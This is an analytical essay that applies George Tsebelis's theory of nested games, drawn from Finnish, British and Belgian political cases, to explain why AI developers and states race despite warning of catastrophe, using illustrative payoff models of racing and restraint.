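# Nested games and apparently reckless moves in the AI race

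## What a nested game is and what counts as a reckless move

A nested game is a game whose payoffs or rules depend on other games that the same actor is playing. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the theory in *Nested Games* (1988), an article on French electoral coalitions, and extended it two years later in a book of the same name. He wanted to explain why experienced politicians make choices that look like mistakes. National leaders, for instance, bargain with other governments while they compete for votes at home, and a concession that looks foolish in the negotiations may gain them enough votes at the next election to be worthwhile. The race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar puzzle, because governments and companies that warn of catastrophe are speeding up anyway.

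### The Finnish presidential election of 1956

*Nested Games and Rationality*, the first chapter of Tsebelis (1990), begins with the election that made Urho Kekkonen president of Finland, an office he held for twenty-five years. A college of 300 electors chose the president, and if no candidate had a majority, the top two went through to a final round. The candidates were Kekkonen, of the Agrarian party; Karl-August Fagerholm, a Socialist; and the sitting president, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, a conservative.

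| Candidate | First round | Second round | First round if all Communists had backed Kekkonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagerholm | 114 | 149 | 72 |
| Kekkonen | 102 | 151 | 144 |
| Paasikivi | 84 | – | 84 |

The Communists had 56 electors and preferred Kekkonen to both Fagerholm and Paasikivi, but 42 of these electors voted for Fagerholm in the first round. They loathed Fagerholm because his government had crushed Communist-inspired strikes in the late 1940s, as Lagerspetz (1993) recounts in *Social Choice in the Real World*, a study of the election that draws on the politicians' memoirs. They voted for him to eliminate Paasikivi. If all 56 had voted for Kekkonen, he would have led the first round comfortably and Fagerholm would have dropped out. The Socialists preferred Paasikivi to Kekkonen, so their 72 votes, added to Paasikivi's own 84, would then have made Paasikivi president. Kekkonen could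 beat Fagerholm in a final, so the Communists gave Fagerholm enough votes to reach it and then all voted for Kekkonen.

Lagerspetz adds important details to this story. Tsebelis's two rounds were the second and third of three ballots, and Paasikivi, aged 85, entered only at the second, as a surprise candidate of the Conservatives and two smaller parties. Thirteen borrowed votes would have been enough to eliminate him, but the Communists lent 42 because they feared that some Socialists would desert to him. The plan nearly failed. The Agrarians had told the Communists to expect five votes from the Swedish-speaking party in the final ballot, but only one or two came. If two of Kekkonen's 151 electors had voted the other way, the Communists would have given the presidency to the candidate they liked least, and historians would now cite the same vote as a blunder, which is why the result of a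 choice is a poor guide to whether it was a good one.

The Socialists could have prevented Kekkonen's victory by withdrawing Fagerholm, because Kekkonen would then have faced Paasikivi and lost. Tsebelis argues that they didn't because their leaders were also playing a second game, inside their own party. They would have had to explain to activists and voters why they were dropping a successful candidate, and the loss of loyalty would have outweighed the gain in the electoral college. The Communist leaders didn't face this problem, because Kekkonen belonged to another party and Communist discipline obliged members to follow the party's decisions.

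Lagerspetz finds this account of the Socialists unconvincing. They had ended up supporting a non-socialist candidate in every earlier presidential election, including Paasikivi in 1950, and most of their activists had opposed Fagerholm. He points to a fight between factions. The party committee had ruled that only a unanimous vote of the party's electors could drop Fagerholm, and the committee's chairman may have preferred Kekkonen to Paasikivi. Ignorance probably played a part too, since Kekkonen's opponents either did not foresee the Communists' manoeuvre or could not be sure of it. Lagerspetz still agrees with Tsebelis that the Socialist leaders were playing two games at once, but he thinks that perhaps nobody in the party intended the outcome, whereas Tsebelis thinks the party chose well, all things considered.

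### Four games that two rivals might be playing

In game theory, a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs, which record how each player values the possible outcomes. Payoffs can reflect anything a player cares about; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions money, being the winner and feeling guilt. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, so that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

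The simplest model of a race has two players, each of whom can race or hold back. Four payoffs then describe a player's position:

- T, for racing while the rival holds back
- R, when both hold back
- P, when both race
- S, for holding back while the rival races

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, the labels that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses for the best known of these games. Only the order in which the rivals rank the four determines which game they are in. The table omits strategies that choose between the two moves at random.

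| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Best response if the rival holds back | Best response if the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Assurance | R, T, P, S | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Race | Hold back | One races, the other holds back |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Race | Race | Both race |

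In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a deadlock, both race because each prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve; the worst result is that neither does. An observer who sees two rivals racing therefore cannot tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or an assurance game without trust.

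Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the AI race. A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while a 2026 essay is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI-safety scenarios, matches the prisoner's dilemma to capability races, chicken to brinkmanship, and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices.

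Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether two states race depends on how much they fear losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. If they fear it little, racing is the only stable outcome. If they fear it more, they can be in an assurance game, and if they fear it enough, each will pause whatever the other does. The model also has a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

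*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) illustrates this dependence with numbers. Each round, players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moves a player forward 1.5 steps, and Safe moves them 1. The payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which make it a deadlock. The player who is ahead at the end collects a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a winner who has played Unsafe may lose everything, and the probability of this rises with the share of rounds they played Unsafe, up to a maximum of *p*.

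Now take two players who each stick to one move for nine rounds, the expected length of the race in the model. Two Safe players get half the prize and 1 point a round, so R = 50 + 9 = 59. A Safe player with an Unsafe rival gets S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Unsafe players must discount their winnings by the risk:

T = (1 − *p*) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − *p*) × 121.6

P = (1 − *p*) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − *p*) × 68

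With *p* at 10%, T is 109.4 and P is 61.2, just above R, so the game is still a deadlock. At 30%, T falls to 85.1 and P to 47.6, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, T is 48.6 and R is the best result, which makes it an assurance game. The game changes type at about 13% and 52%. So two observers who disagree only about the chance that cutting corners ends in ruin can disagree completely about whether racing makes sense, even before they consider any other arena.

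### Tsebelis's claim

Game theory assumes that players choose their best responses to given rules and payoffs, so it doesn't allow for a choice that is simply bad. Tsebelis reasons that when an observer thinks an actor has made a bad choice, one of them must be wrong. If it is the actor, he is either unable to choose rationally or mistaken. Tsebelis considers incapacity unimportant in politics and mistakes infrequent, because people who recognise a mistake will presumably correct it, though that assumption is contestable. He therefore concludes that the observer is usually the one who is wrong.

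He claims that if an actor has adequate information, meaning that the actor knows enough about the options and their results to choose well, a choice appears suboptimal because "the observer's perspective is incomplete". The observer is watching only one of the several games the actor is playing.

An arena here is a setting in which an actor plays one game with a particular set of others, and the principal arena is the one the observer is studying. Tsebelis distinguishes two kinds of nested game. In *games in multiple arenas*, events elsewhere change the payoffs in the principal arena, as the Socialists' internal politics did in his account of 1956. In *institutional design*, the actor tries to change the rules and so gains an option the observer had overlooked. Tsebelis develops a full theory only for games in multiple arenas. Institutional design involves political invention, and he doubts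 that anyone yet knows enough about the laws of such invention to do more than classify the results.

Tsebelis analyses the small game in the principal arena and lets its payoffs vary with what happens in the other arenas. A game theorist might object that this needs no new name, because one could list every actor in every arena, with all their strategies and all the rule changes they might attempt, and solve the whole thing as one giant game. Tsebelis accepts that this would work in principle, since an actor and an observer who both solved the giant game could not disagree about the best move, but he rejects it because nobody can do it in practice. His own approach needs only school algebra and shows where the actor and observer disagree.

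Tsebelis also claims that if actors are rational and adequately informed, nested games are the only explanation of apparently suboptimal choices. This seems too strong, because an observer can look at the right arena and still misread it, by putting the payoffs T, R, P and S in the wrong order or by failing to look one round ahead. The Communists' vote for Fagerholm puzzles only an observer who makes that kind of mistake, and no second arena is needed to explain it. The explanation also risks circularity, since with enough imagination one can find another arena to excuse almost any decision. It is convincing only where there is separate evidence that the arena existed and that the actor cared about it.

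### Race moves and the two complaints about them

In this report, a race move is a decision that gains speed or position in AI development but reduces safety. Examples include releasing a model before its tests are complete and weakening a safeguard because a competitor has none. The Unsafe option in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment is a simplified version of such a move. Buying more chips counts only if it leaves less time or money for precautions.

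People who call such moves reckless may mean that they are unsafe or that they are self-defeating. An unsafe move raises the chance of serious harm, much of which would fall on people who had no say. Roussel and colleagues trace the formal version of this worry to a model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors skimp on precautions as the pressure grows. A self-defeating move is a bad way for the actor to get what it wants. According to Roussel and colleagues' summary, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes great-power conflict and loss of control so much more likely that restraint is the only sound strategy even for a self-interested state. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan frames the puzzle as an investment problem. Standard theory favours waiting under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating while acknowledging that misaligned AI could bring a global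 catastrophe.

The complaints assume different goals, and often different principal arenas. People who object on safety grounds are looking at the game between the developer and everyone exposed to the risk. Those who call the move self-defeating are looking at the contest with the rival, and asking whether the move helps to win it or whether winning would be worth having. A company that takes its competitor's customers with a poorly tested product that harms third parties has been reckless in the safety sense, but has benefited from the move. If a company rushes out a product so faulty that its own customers leave, the move is self-defeating even if nobody is harmed.

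Tsebelis's theory explains only self-defeating moves, because "suboptimal" in it always means worse by the actor's own standards. If a developer didn't care about safety, we wouldn't need a second arena to explain its carelessness. But the leading developers say they do care. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, cited by Roussel and colleagues, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If they meant it, a move that adds to that risk is also suboptimal by their own standards, so both complaints apply. Both also apply to states when the harm is a loss of control, because in Roussel and colleagues' model that harms the winner of the race as much as the loser.

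There are three competing explanations for such moves, and the 1956 election offers an example of each. First, an actor may lose ground in the race, or accept more danger than it would like, to gain something in another arena, such as an election or a funding market. Tsebelis understood the Socialists this way. Second, the move may be the best response within the race itself, and the observer may have misjudged the payoffs, as a casual onlooker would have done with the Communists. Third, the actor may be wrong about the options, the rival or the risk, and would choose differently if better informed. The Socialists might have done so had they been certain where 42 Communist votes were going.

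## How a second arena changes the best move

### Variable payoffs

Tsebelis first used variable payoffs, his technique for combining arenas, in *Nested Games*, where the payoffs between two parties in a French coalition depend on the larger contest between that coalition and its opponents. He thought that government coalitions, factions inside parties, international alliances and class conflict had roughly the same structure. The third chapter of the book version turns the technique into a general method for two-player games. *No hard feelings* (Willis and Indridason, 2025) extends the French work to elections from 1958 to 2012.

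In one of Tsebelis's examples, an observer could study a wage negotiation of the 1960s in isolation but would have to consider the 1973 oil shock to understand one in the 1970s. The rules for juries and supreme courts are meant to cut such connections by excluding everything but the case. Parliaments, by contrast, debate in public and face regular elections, so voters' reactions affect what members stand to gain or lose.

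Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), which asks when states cooperate without a higher authority, gives another example from trade policy, citing Timothy McKeown's work on tariffs. In a downturn, governments see less advantage in mutual openness (R) over mutual protection (P), and more advantage in protecting their market alone (T) over opening it alone (S). The trading partners still have the same options, but the changed payoffs may make it a different game.

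Tsebelis's approach saves work when, for example, two AI developers each have one investor. Each developer can race or hold back. Each investor sees what its developer did and then decides whether to fund it, so the investor has four strategies: always fund, never fund, fund only racing, or fund only restraint. The full game has 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of strategies, with a payoff for each of the four players. The analyst can instead work out how the investors will behave, then add the value of the funding to the developers' payoffs, which leaves a game with four outcomes.

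In the small game, the investors can no longer react to what happens in the race. They may fund racing only because they expect the rival to race. If so, an agreement between the developers to hold back would also remove the financial reward for racing, an effect the small game would leave out.

The technique also assumes that the same move counts in both arenas. If an impressive demonstration would please investors as much as an early release, the developer could give the demonstration, raise the money and still hold back the release. The need for money would then be a poor explanation for an early release.

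### Two developers and a funding arena

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. In the race alone, each gets 4 if both hold back (R) and 1 if both race (P). If only one races, it gets 3 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). This is an assurance game. A developer that races against a restrained rival gets 3 when it could have had 4 by holding back, so an observer who looks only at the race will think the move irrational.

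Suppose that racing also earns 2 in a funding arena, whatever the rival does. The outside weight, *w*, is how much a developer values results in that arena relative to those in the race. At *w* = 1, it values a unit of funding as much as a unit in the race. *Elite Interaction and Constitution Building in Consociational Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1990) uses a similar device for countries such as Belgium, where the leaders of divided communities share power. The leaders may see a different game from the one their followers see. Once the leaders take elections into account, a weighting scheme determines which game they are playing.

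With the funding included, the payoffs for racing become:

T = 3 + 2*w*

P = 1 + 2*w*

The payoffs for holding back stay at R = 4 and S = 0.

| *w* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Assurance |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | Assurance |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 | Deadlock |

T exceeds R when *w* is above 0.5, and P exceeds R when *w* is above 1.5. So the game is an assurance game below 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma between 0.5 and 1.5, and a deadlock above 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, the developer gives a third of its concern to funding and two-thirds to the race. Racing can therefore be its best move whatever the rival does, even if it cares mainly about the race.

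More generally, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the weighted outside reward exceeds R − T, which is 1 here, and deadlock when it exceeds R − P, which is 3. Only the product of the reward and the weight matters, so a developer that cares a little about an enormous funding round may behave like one that cares a lot about a small one. An analyst who is free to choose *w* can produce any of the three games, so the risk of circularity remains.

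What anyone could do about the race depends heavily on whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. At *w* = 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 from mutual racing and would get 4 from mutual restraint, so both would benefit from an agreement they could enforce. At *w* = 2, they are in a deadlock. Each gets 5 from mutual racing and would get only 4 from mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to want an agreement about the race alone. Oye, following Harrison Wagner, advises observers of conflict to suspect a deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

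Funding can also cause a race when *w* is below 0.5, by raising the amount of trust that restraint requires. Let *q* be the probability a developer gives to its rival holding back. Then its expected payoffs are:

Hold back: 4*q*

Race: (3 + 2*w*)*q* + (1 + 2*w*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*w* + 2*q*

Holding back is better only if *q* is greater than 0.5 + *w*. Without the funding arena, the developer needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. At *w* = 0.25 it needs to be more than 75% confident, and at *w* = 0.4 more than 90%. Fairly weak pressure from investors can push a wary developer into racing, even though it would still prefer that both held back.

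The two developers may have different outside weights. Tsebelis makes this point about the Belgian case, where the two sides may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose that developer A has *w* = 1 and developer B, which has all the money it needs, has *w* = 0. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but its best response to A racing is to race too. A ends up with 3 and B with 1, although both would have got 4 from mutual restraint. B has no financial motive to race and does so only in response to A, so a second arena can explain why a race began without explaining the conduct of everyone in it.

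The outcome also depends on what the investors reward. So far they have rewarded racing itself. If they reward only being ahead, a developer earns the extra 2 when it races and its rival holds back, but not when both race. T is still 3 + 2*w*, but P stays at 1. The game still becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *w* exceeds 0.5, but no value of *w* makes it a deadlock. In a single round of that prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and neither receives the investors' reward.

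### When the race has many rounds

AI developers make such choices repeatedly, with each new model, so each can enforce restraint by threatening to race in future if the other races now. In the harshest version of this threat, a developer holds back until its rival first races, and then races forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategy GRIM. John Nash described it in comments on a 1950 experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two colleagues at RAND, and noted that it is an equilibrium if the game is repeated indefinitely.

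That result depends on how much the players care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and lies between 0 and 1. If both developers play GRIM, the two options are worth:

Holding back for ever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Racing from now on: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

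In the example, T − R is 2*w* − 1. T − P is always 2 because the funding raises T and P equally. So restraint can hold when δ is at least *w* − 0.5.

At *w* = 1, the developers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the truce. A developer that breaks the truce gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 3 instead of 4 in every later round. If the next round counts for 0.6 as much as this one, holding back is worth 10 and racing 9.5. If it counts for only 0.4 as much, holding back is worth about 6.7 and racing 7. The required discount factor rises from 0 at *w* = 0.5 to 1 at *w* = 1.5, where the deadlock begins and no amount of patience can sustain the truce.

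A low discount factor may reflect impatience or doubt about whether there will be another round. Nash pointed out that the two are mathematically equivalent. For example, a developer might value next year's results at 90% of this year's and think there is a 30% chance that the race will be over by then. Its discount factor would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is enough for restraint at *w* = 1, but not at *w* = 1.2, which requires 0.7. So a developer that expects someone to win the race soon has less reason to hold back, however patient it is.

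Restraint is even harder to sustain if everyone knows which round will be the last. Rasmusen explains why in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both race. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't always behave this way. The colleagues whom Flood and Dresher recruited played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times and did not race in every round. Nash remarked that human beings cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Howard Raiffa saw similar behaviour in informal experiments at around the same time. But these players had little at stake, and a company with billions of dollars at stake in the last round might think harder about it.

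The threat also works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Oye stresses the ability to recognise a breach and respond in kind. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the developer collects T twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ *w* − 0.5. At *w* = 1, this raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.71. A rival will notice an early release immediately, but might take much longer to discover that a company has cut its internal testing.

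GRIM has further weaknesses as a model of AI development. It treats every round as the same game, so the injured side can always retaliate. If one successful breach brings a decisive lead, retaliation may be impossible, and the formula will make restraint look easier than it is. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor, so patience makes restraint possible, but developers still need some way to reach it.

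### How each payoff affects cooperation

Tsebelis finds that in repeated games with variable payoffs, cooperation becomes more likely as R and S rise, and less likely as T and P rise. In *Nested Games* he notes that this applies to the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the assurance game. The result holds only if the players can make their moves depend on each other's, as coalition partners can when they adjust to one another over time.

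As Oye points out, only the ranking of the payoffs matters in theory when a game is played once, so a change in their size may have no effect. Two developers who meet once will both race whether *w* is 0.6 or 1.4, because both games are prisoner's dilemmas. If they meet repeatedly and play GRIM, restraint requires a discount factor of only 0.1 at *w* = 0.6, but 0.9 at *w* = 1.4.

In the formula for GRIM, a higher T makes a breach more profitable, a higher R makes the truce more valuable, and a higher P makes the punishment milder. S doesn't appear because two developers who both play GRIM never leave each other exposed, but S does matter when a developer is unsure what its rival will do.

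When *w* = 1 and δ = 0.6, a developer whose rival plays GRIM earns 10 by also playing GRIM and 9.5 by racing from the start. But if the rival races regardless, a developer that holds back earns 0 in the first round, when racing would have earned 3. With 0.5 to gain and 3 to lose, the developer needs to be about 86% sure that the rival will reciprocate for GRIM to be the better choice. If developers were compensated when their restraint was not returned, so that S rose to 2, the possible loss would fall to 1 and the required confidence to about 67%.

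Predicting how an outside event will affect cooperation requires working out which payoffs it changes and adding up the effects. An increase in *w* raises T and P, and both make restraint less likely. Other events are harder to judge. Growth in the whole market for AI might raise both R and T, which have opposite effects on restraint, so the net effect depends on how much each rises.

Tsebelis compares each party's behaviour with its own behaviour in other circumstances, rather than with the other party's, because an additional seat in parliament may be worth more to the Communists than to the Socialists. Similarly, the theory predicts that an AI company will be more inclined to race when its own need for money grows, but it doesn't follow that the company with the greater need will race more than its rival, because the two may value success in the race quite differently.

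### When outside arenas help restraint

A second arena can also discourage racing. At *w* = 1, T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. If cautious customers add an amount *h* to a developer's payoff when it holds back, R becomes 4 + *h* and S becomes *h*. Once *h* exceeds 1, R is greater than T, and the developers are back in an assurance game. Once *h* exceeds 3, S is also greater than P, and each developer will hold back whatever the other does, like the committed free traders in Oye's essay, who believe in opening their own country's market even if other countries keep theirs closed.

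Outside rewards for racing and restraint offset each other, so showing that investors pressed a developer to race isn't enough. Its customers, staff or insurers may have pressed just as hard for restraint.

A second arena can also help rivals cooperate when they meet in both, which economists call multimarket contact. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed it in a 1990 article about firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. If one firm undercuts the other in one market, the other can retaliate in all of them, but a firm that expects this may as well undercut everywhere. If the firms and markets are identical and production has constant returns to scale, the gain from undercutting and the punishment grow in proportion, so contact in more markets makes no difference. Contact helps when the markets differ, because the firms can use a strong threat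 in one to support cooperation in another.

The two developers can do the same. Suppose *w* = 1 and δ = 0.4, which is too low for restraint in the race alone. A breach gains a developer 1 now, and the later losses of 1 a round are worth only 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. But the developers also warn each other about attacks on their computer systems. Keeping a warning secret gains a developer 1, while losing the other's warnings would leave it 4 worse off in every later round, a loss worth 2.67 now. If each threatens to end both kinds of cooperation after any breach, a developer that cheats on both gains 2 and loses 3.33, so restraint in the race now holds.

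Linking the arenas can backfire if the developers are less patient. At δ = 0.25, they would still exchange warnings if they kept the arenas separate, because a breach would gain 1 but lead to later losses worth 1.33. Restraint in the race would fail. If they insisted on cooperating in both arenas or neither, breaching both would gain 2 and lead to later losses worth only 1.67, so they could lose the warnings too.

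Investors alone cannot provide this kind of help. A developer's rival takes no part in the developer's dealings with investors, so it can't use those dealings to punish a breach. Linkage requires the same opponents in both arenas, or at least opponents who coordinate their responses.

Diplomats also link issues to trade concessions. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that linkage can produce agreements when a separate deal on each issue would leave one side worse off. A government gives way on an issue it cares about less in return for a concession on one it cares about more.

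Such a trade can even overcome a deadlock. Suppose that developer A has *w* = 2, so it gets 5 from mutual racing and only 4 from mutual restraint. Developer B has *w* = 0, so it gets 1 from mutual racing and 4 from mutual restraint. B could offer A some computing capacity, worth 2 to A, as long as both hold back. A's payoff from mutual restraint then rises to 6, above the 5 from mutual racing but below the 7 from racing alone. A is now in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint can hold if A's discount factor is at least 0.5.

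If providing the computing capacity also lowers B's payoff by 2, B gets 2 from mutual restraint instead of 4. That is still more than the 1 it gets from mutual racing, but less than the 3 it would get from racing alone, so B also needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement. If B has spare capacity and the offer lowers its payoff by only 1, it gets 3 from mutual restraint, the same as from racing alone, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement.

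## How the theory was tested on parties in Britain, Belgium and France

Tsebelis applied his theory to three puzzles from Western European politics. He chose cases with different actors and subjects to show how widely it could be used.

| Country | Apparently suboptimal choice | Principal arena | Other arenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Labour activists reject a moderate MP and risk losing the seat | Activists and their MP | Competition between Labour and the Conservatives |
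| Belgium | Leaders known for compromise start a conflict | Bargaining among party leaders | Each leader's relations with followers |
| France | A party lets the opposing coalition win a seat instead of helping its ally | The national alliance between two parties | Local contests between the coalitions and between the allies |

He picked cases that were already puzzling, so explaining the odd choice isn't enough. A model should also predict when parties will and won't make such choices.

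### Labour activists and their MPs

In July 1975, the local Labour party in Newham North-East, in London, rejected its MP, Reginald Prentice, then a Labour cabinet minister, as its candidate for the next election. By 1979 he had joined the Conservatives, and he became a minister in Margaret Thatcher's government. The book version of *Nested Games* adds that his successor as Labour candidate gave up the nomination just before the 1979 election because the activists thought he wasn't left-wing enough either.

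Bermondsey, another London seat, is the clearer example of a loss. Hovi (1992) quotes Tsebelis's account in *Patrick Dunleavy*, a joint review of books by Dunleavy, Kliemt and Tsebelis. The sitting MP, Bob Mellish, resigned under pressure from local activists, and Labour nominated their leader, Peter Tatchell. In the 1983 by-election, Conservatives and former Labour supporters voted for the Liberal, who took one of Labour's safest seats in the London area by about nine thousand votes.

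Tsebelis starts with a single game in which the MP and the activists move in turn. This version can't explain why activists would ever deselect an MP. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activists value a left-wing MP at 3, a moderate Labour MP at 1 and the loss of the seat at 0, and that replacing a moderate would lose the seat. The activists then do better to keep a moderate MP, which is worth 1 to them, than to lose the seat, which is worth 0. The MP knows this and stays moderate, so the activists never deselect anyone.

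He then changes the model in four ways. He adds a third player, Labour's National Executive Committee, which might side with the MP. He lets the game repeat, and he drops the assumption that the players know each other's preferences. Finally, he places the dispute inside the competition between Labour and the Conservatives, which changes what the activists stand to gain or lose.

Activists can bluff when an MP is unsure of their preferences. Suppose that the MP gets 3 for keeping the seat as a moderate, 2 for keeping it as a left-winger and 0 for losing the nomination. Let *t* be the MP's estimate of the probability that the activists would rather lose the seat than tolerate a moderate. Staying moderate then gives the MP an average payoff of 3(1 − *t*), so moving left is better once *t* is above one-third. Activists who do care about the seat therefore have a reason to act as if they didn't.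 They lose 1 now by deselecting a moderate, but gain 2 in the next round if this frightens the next MP into moving left. That gain makes up for the loss if their discount factor is at least 0.5.

Tsebelis concludes that the activists were building a reputation for toughness, which would deter MPs from being moderate and make the National Executive Committee hesitate to fight a local party. He also criticises earlier researchers who judged the strength of local parties by counting deselection disputes and seeing who won. If the threat of deselection works, MPs move left and there is nothing to dispute, so a constituency with no disputes may have very powerful activists.

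This explanation of Bermondsey has two problems. First, when Labour loses a seat, the local activists no longer have an MP to frighten. Much of the benefit goes to activists elsewhere, who gave up nothing, so the model needs a reason why one local party would make the sacrifice for the others. Second, the activists may simply have expected to win with the MP they wanted, since the seat was very safe and the new candidate was their own leader. If so, they misjudged the voters and their choice was a mistake.

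Hovi admires how Tsebelis starts with the simplest model and makes it more realistic step by step. He also welcomes the use of explicit models in comparative politics, where they were rare. But he finds it puzzling that Tsebelis drops the mathematics when he moves from the single game to a repeated game with incomplete information, since complicated models generally need more mathematics. Tsebelis could have specified the exact conditions under which the strategies form an equilibrium, and put the technical material in an appendix.

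Hovi doubts that this would have changed the main conclusions, but the missing conditions are very important for testing the theory. We need them to work out how safe a seat, how patient the activists and how uncertain the MP must be before a deselection is worthwhile. Without them, the model is compatible with activists either rejecting or keeping their MP. The British case shows that deselection could be rational, but the model redescribes the events more than it predicts them.

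### Belgian leaders and their followers

Belgium has deep divisions between Dutch and French speakers, yet its politics had a reputation for compromise. Some political scientists credited the moderation of party leaders, while others credited package deals across several issues. Tsebelis objects that if these explanations were correct, leaders would have no reason to start conflicts, and Belgium would not need institutions designed to limit conflict.

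In his model, the leaders see their dealings as a game of chicken, with a breakdown as the worst outcome. Their followers may see a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and so prefer a breakdown to giving way.

An invented example shows how the two views combine. Let T be a side's payoff for standing firm while the other gives way, and let the other letters follow the same pattern. The leaders' own payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, which is chicken. Their followers' payoffs are T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, which is a deadlock. A leader who adds the followers' payoffs with an outside weight of *w* has:

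T = 4 + 4*w*

R = 3 + 2*w*

S = 2 + *w*

P = 1 + 3*w*

The leader is playing chicken if *w* is below 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 0.5 and 2, and deadlock if it is above 2.

This gives leaders a reason to start a conflict. Suppose the Flemish leaders stir up their supporters until *w* = 1, while the French-speaking leaders remain at *w* = 0. The Flemish threat to stand firm is now credible, because the Flemish leaders will do so whatever the other side does. The French-speaking leaders get 2 by giving way and 1 by standing firm, so they give way. But if both groups of leaders stir up their supporters, both will stand firm and the talks will break down.

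Wikisum's *Tsebelis*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, describes a similar tactic and distinguishes minor from major issues. On minor issues the leaders play a repeated game and can trade favours, or a federal system can give each group control of its own affairs. On major issues neither side will concede in return for a future favour, so the game is effectively played once. The leaders can still agree if they negotiate in secret, because their followers can't react to what they don't know. The notes give the Egmont Pact as the example.

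Prime Minister Leo Tindemans and the chairmen of the coalition parties signed the pact on 24 May 1977. Mares (2010) explains in a fact sheet that the pact was meant to settle the conflict between the language communities for good. It gave the communities and regions their own councils. It also allowed French speakers in certain Flemish municipalities around Brussels to register in the capital and vote for candidates there. In return, the Dutch speakers of Brussels received guarantees.

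The negotiators kept their talks very private. In the memoir chapter *Het einde van het Egmontpact* ("The end of the Egmont Pact"), Tindemans writes that the chairmen made secret deals that he knew nothing about, even though he was forming the government. A second round of talks followed at the Stuyvenberg palace to turn the pact into legislation. Deweerdt (1979), in *Overzicht van het Belgisch politiek gebeuren in 1978*, a survey of that year's Belgian politics, reports that Tindemans was said to have threatened sanctions against anyone who leaked to the press.

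The theory implies that publicity raises *w* and makes the bargain harder to keep, and much of what followed fits. Flemish opponents formed an Anti-Egmont Committee and demonstrated at Dilbeek in October 1977. The negotiators then limited the right to register in Brussels to twenty years in most of the municipalities concerned. By August 1978, a newspaper had printed a nearly verbatim account of a cabinet meeting, and a colleague had told Tindemans that no two senators of his own party, the Flemish Christian Democrats, still supported the pact. Tindemans resigned on 11 October, ending both his government and the pact.

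Followers' anger doesn't fully explain the crisis. In March 1978, more than four months after the Dilbeek demonstration, the government still won a confidence vote on the agreement in the lower house by 153 to 32, with 10 abstentions. Deweerdt counts only five dissenters from the governing parties in that vote, three of whom abstained. The crisis came over the summer, after the Council of State, which advises on the legality of bills, found that many provisions were unconstitutional. André Cools, the leader of the French-speaking Socialists, had opposed even asking for its opinion. The secrecy that may have made the pact possible by excluding voters also excluded people who could have spotted its legal defects.

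Tindemans had brought down his own government, so he had a motive to emphasise the constitution. But his diary suggests that the leaders did not know how much their followers cared. At a meeting of Christian Democratic ministers on 8 August, Mark Eyskens warned of trouble if the government pressed ahead, while Rika De Backer asked which Fleming was losing any sleep over it. A week later, Tindemans wrote that his party had entered the coalition without a plan and had walked unwittingly into a trap set by Cools. These passages describe a mistake and cast doubt on whether the leaders had adequate information, as Tsebelis's theory requires.

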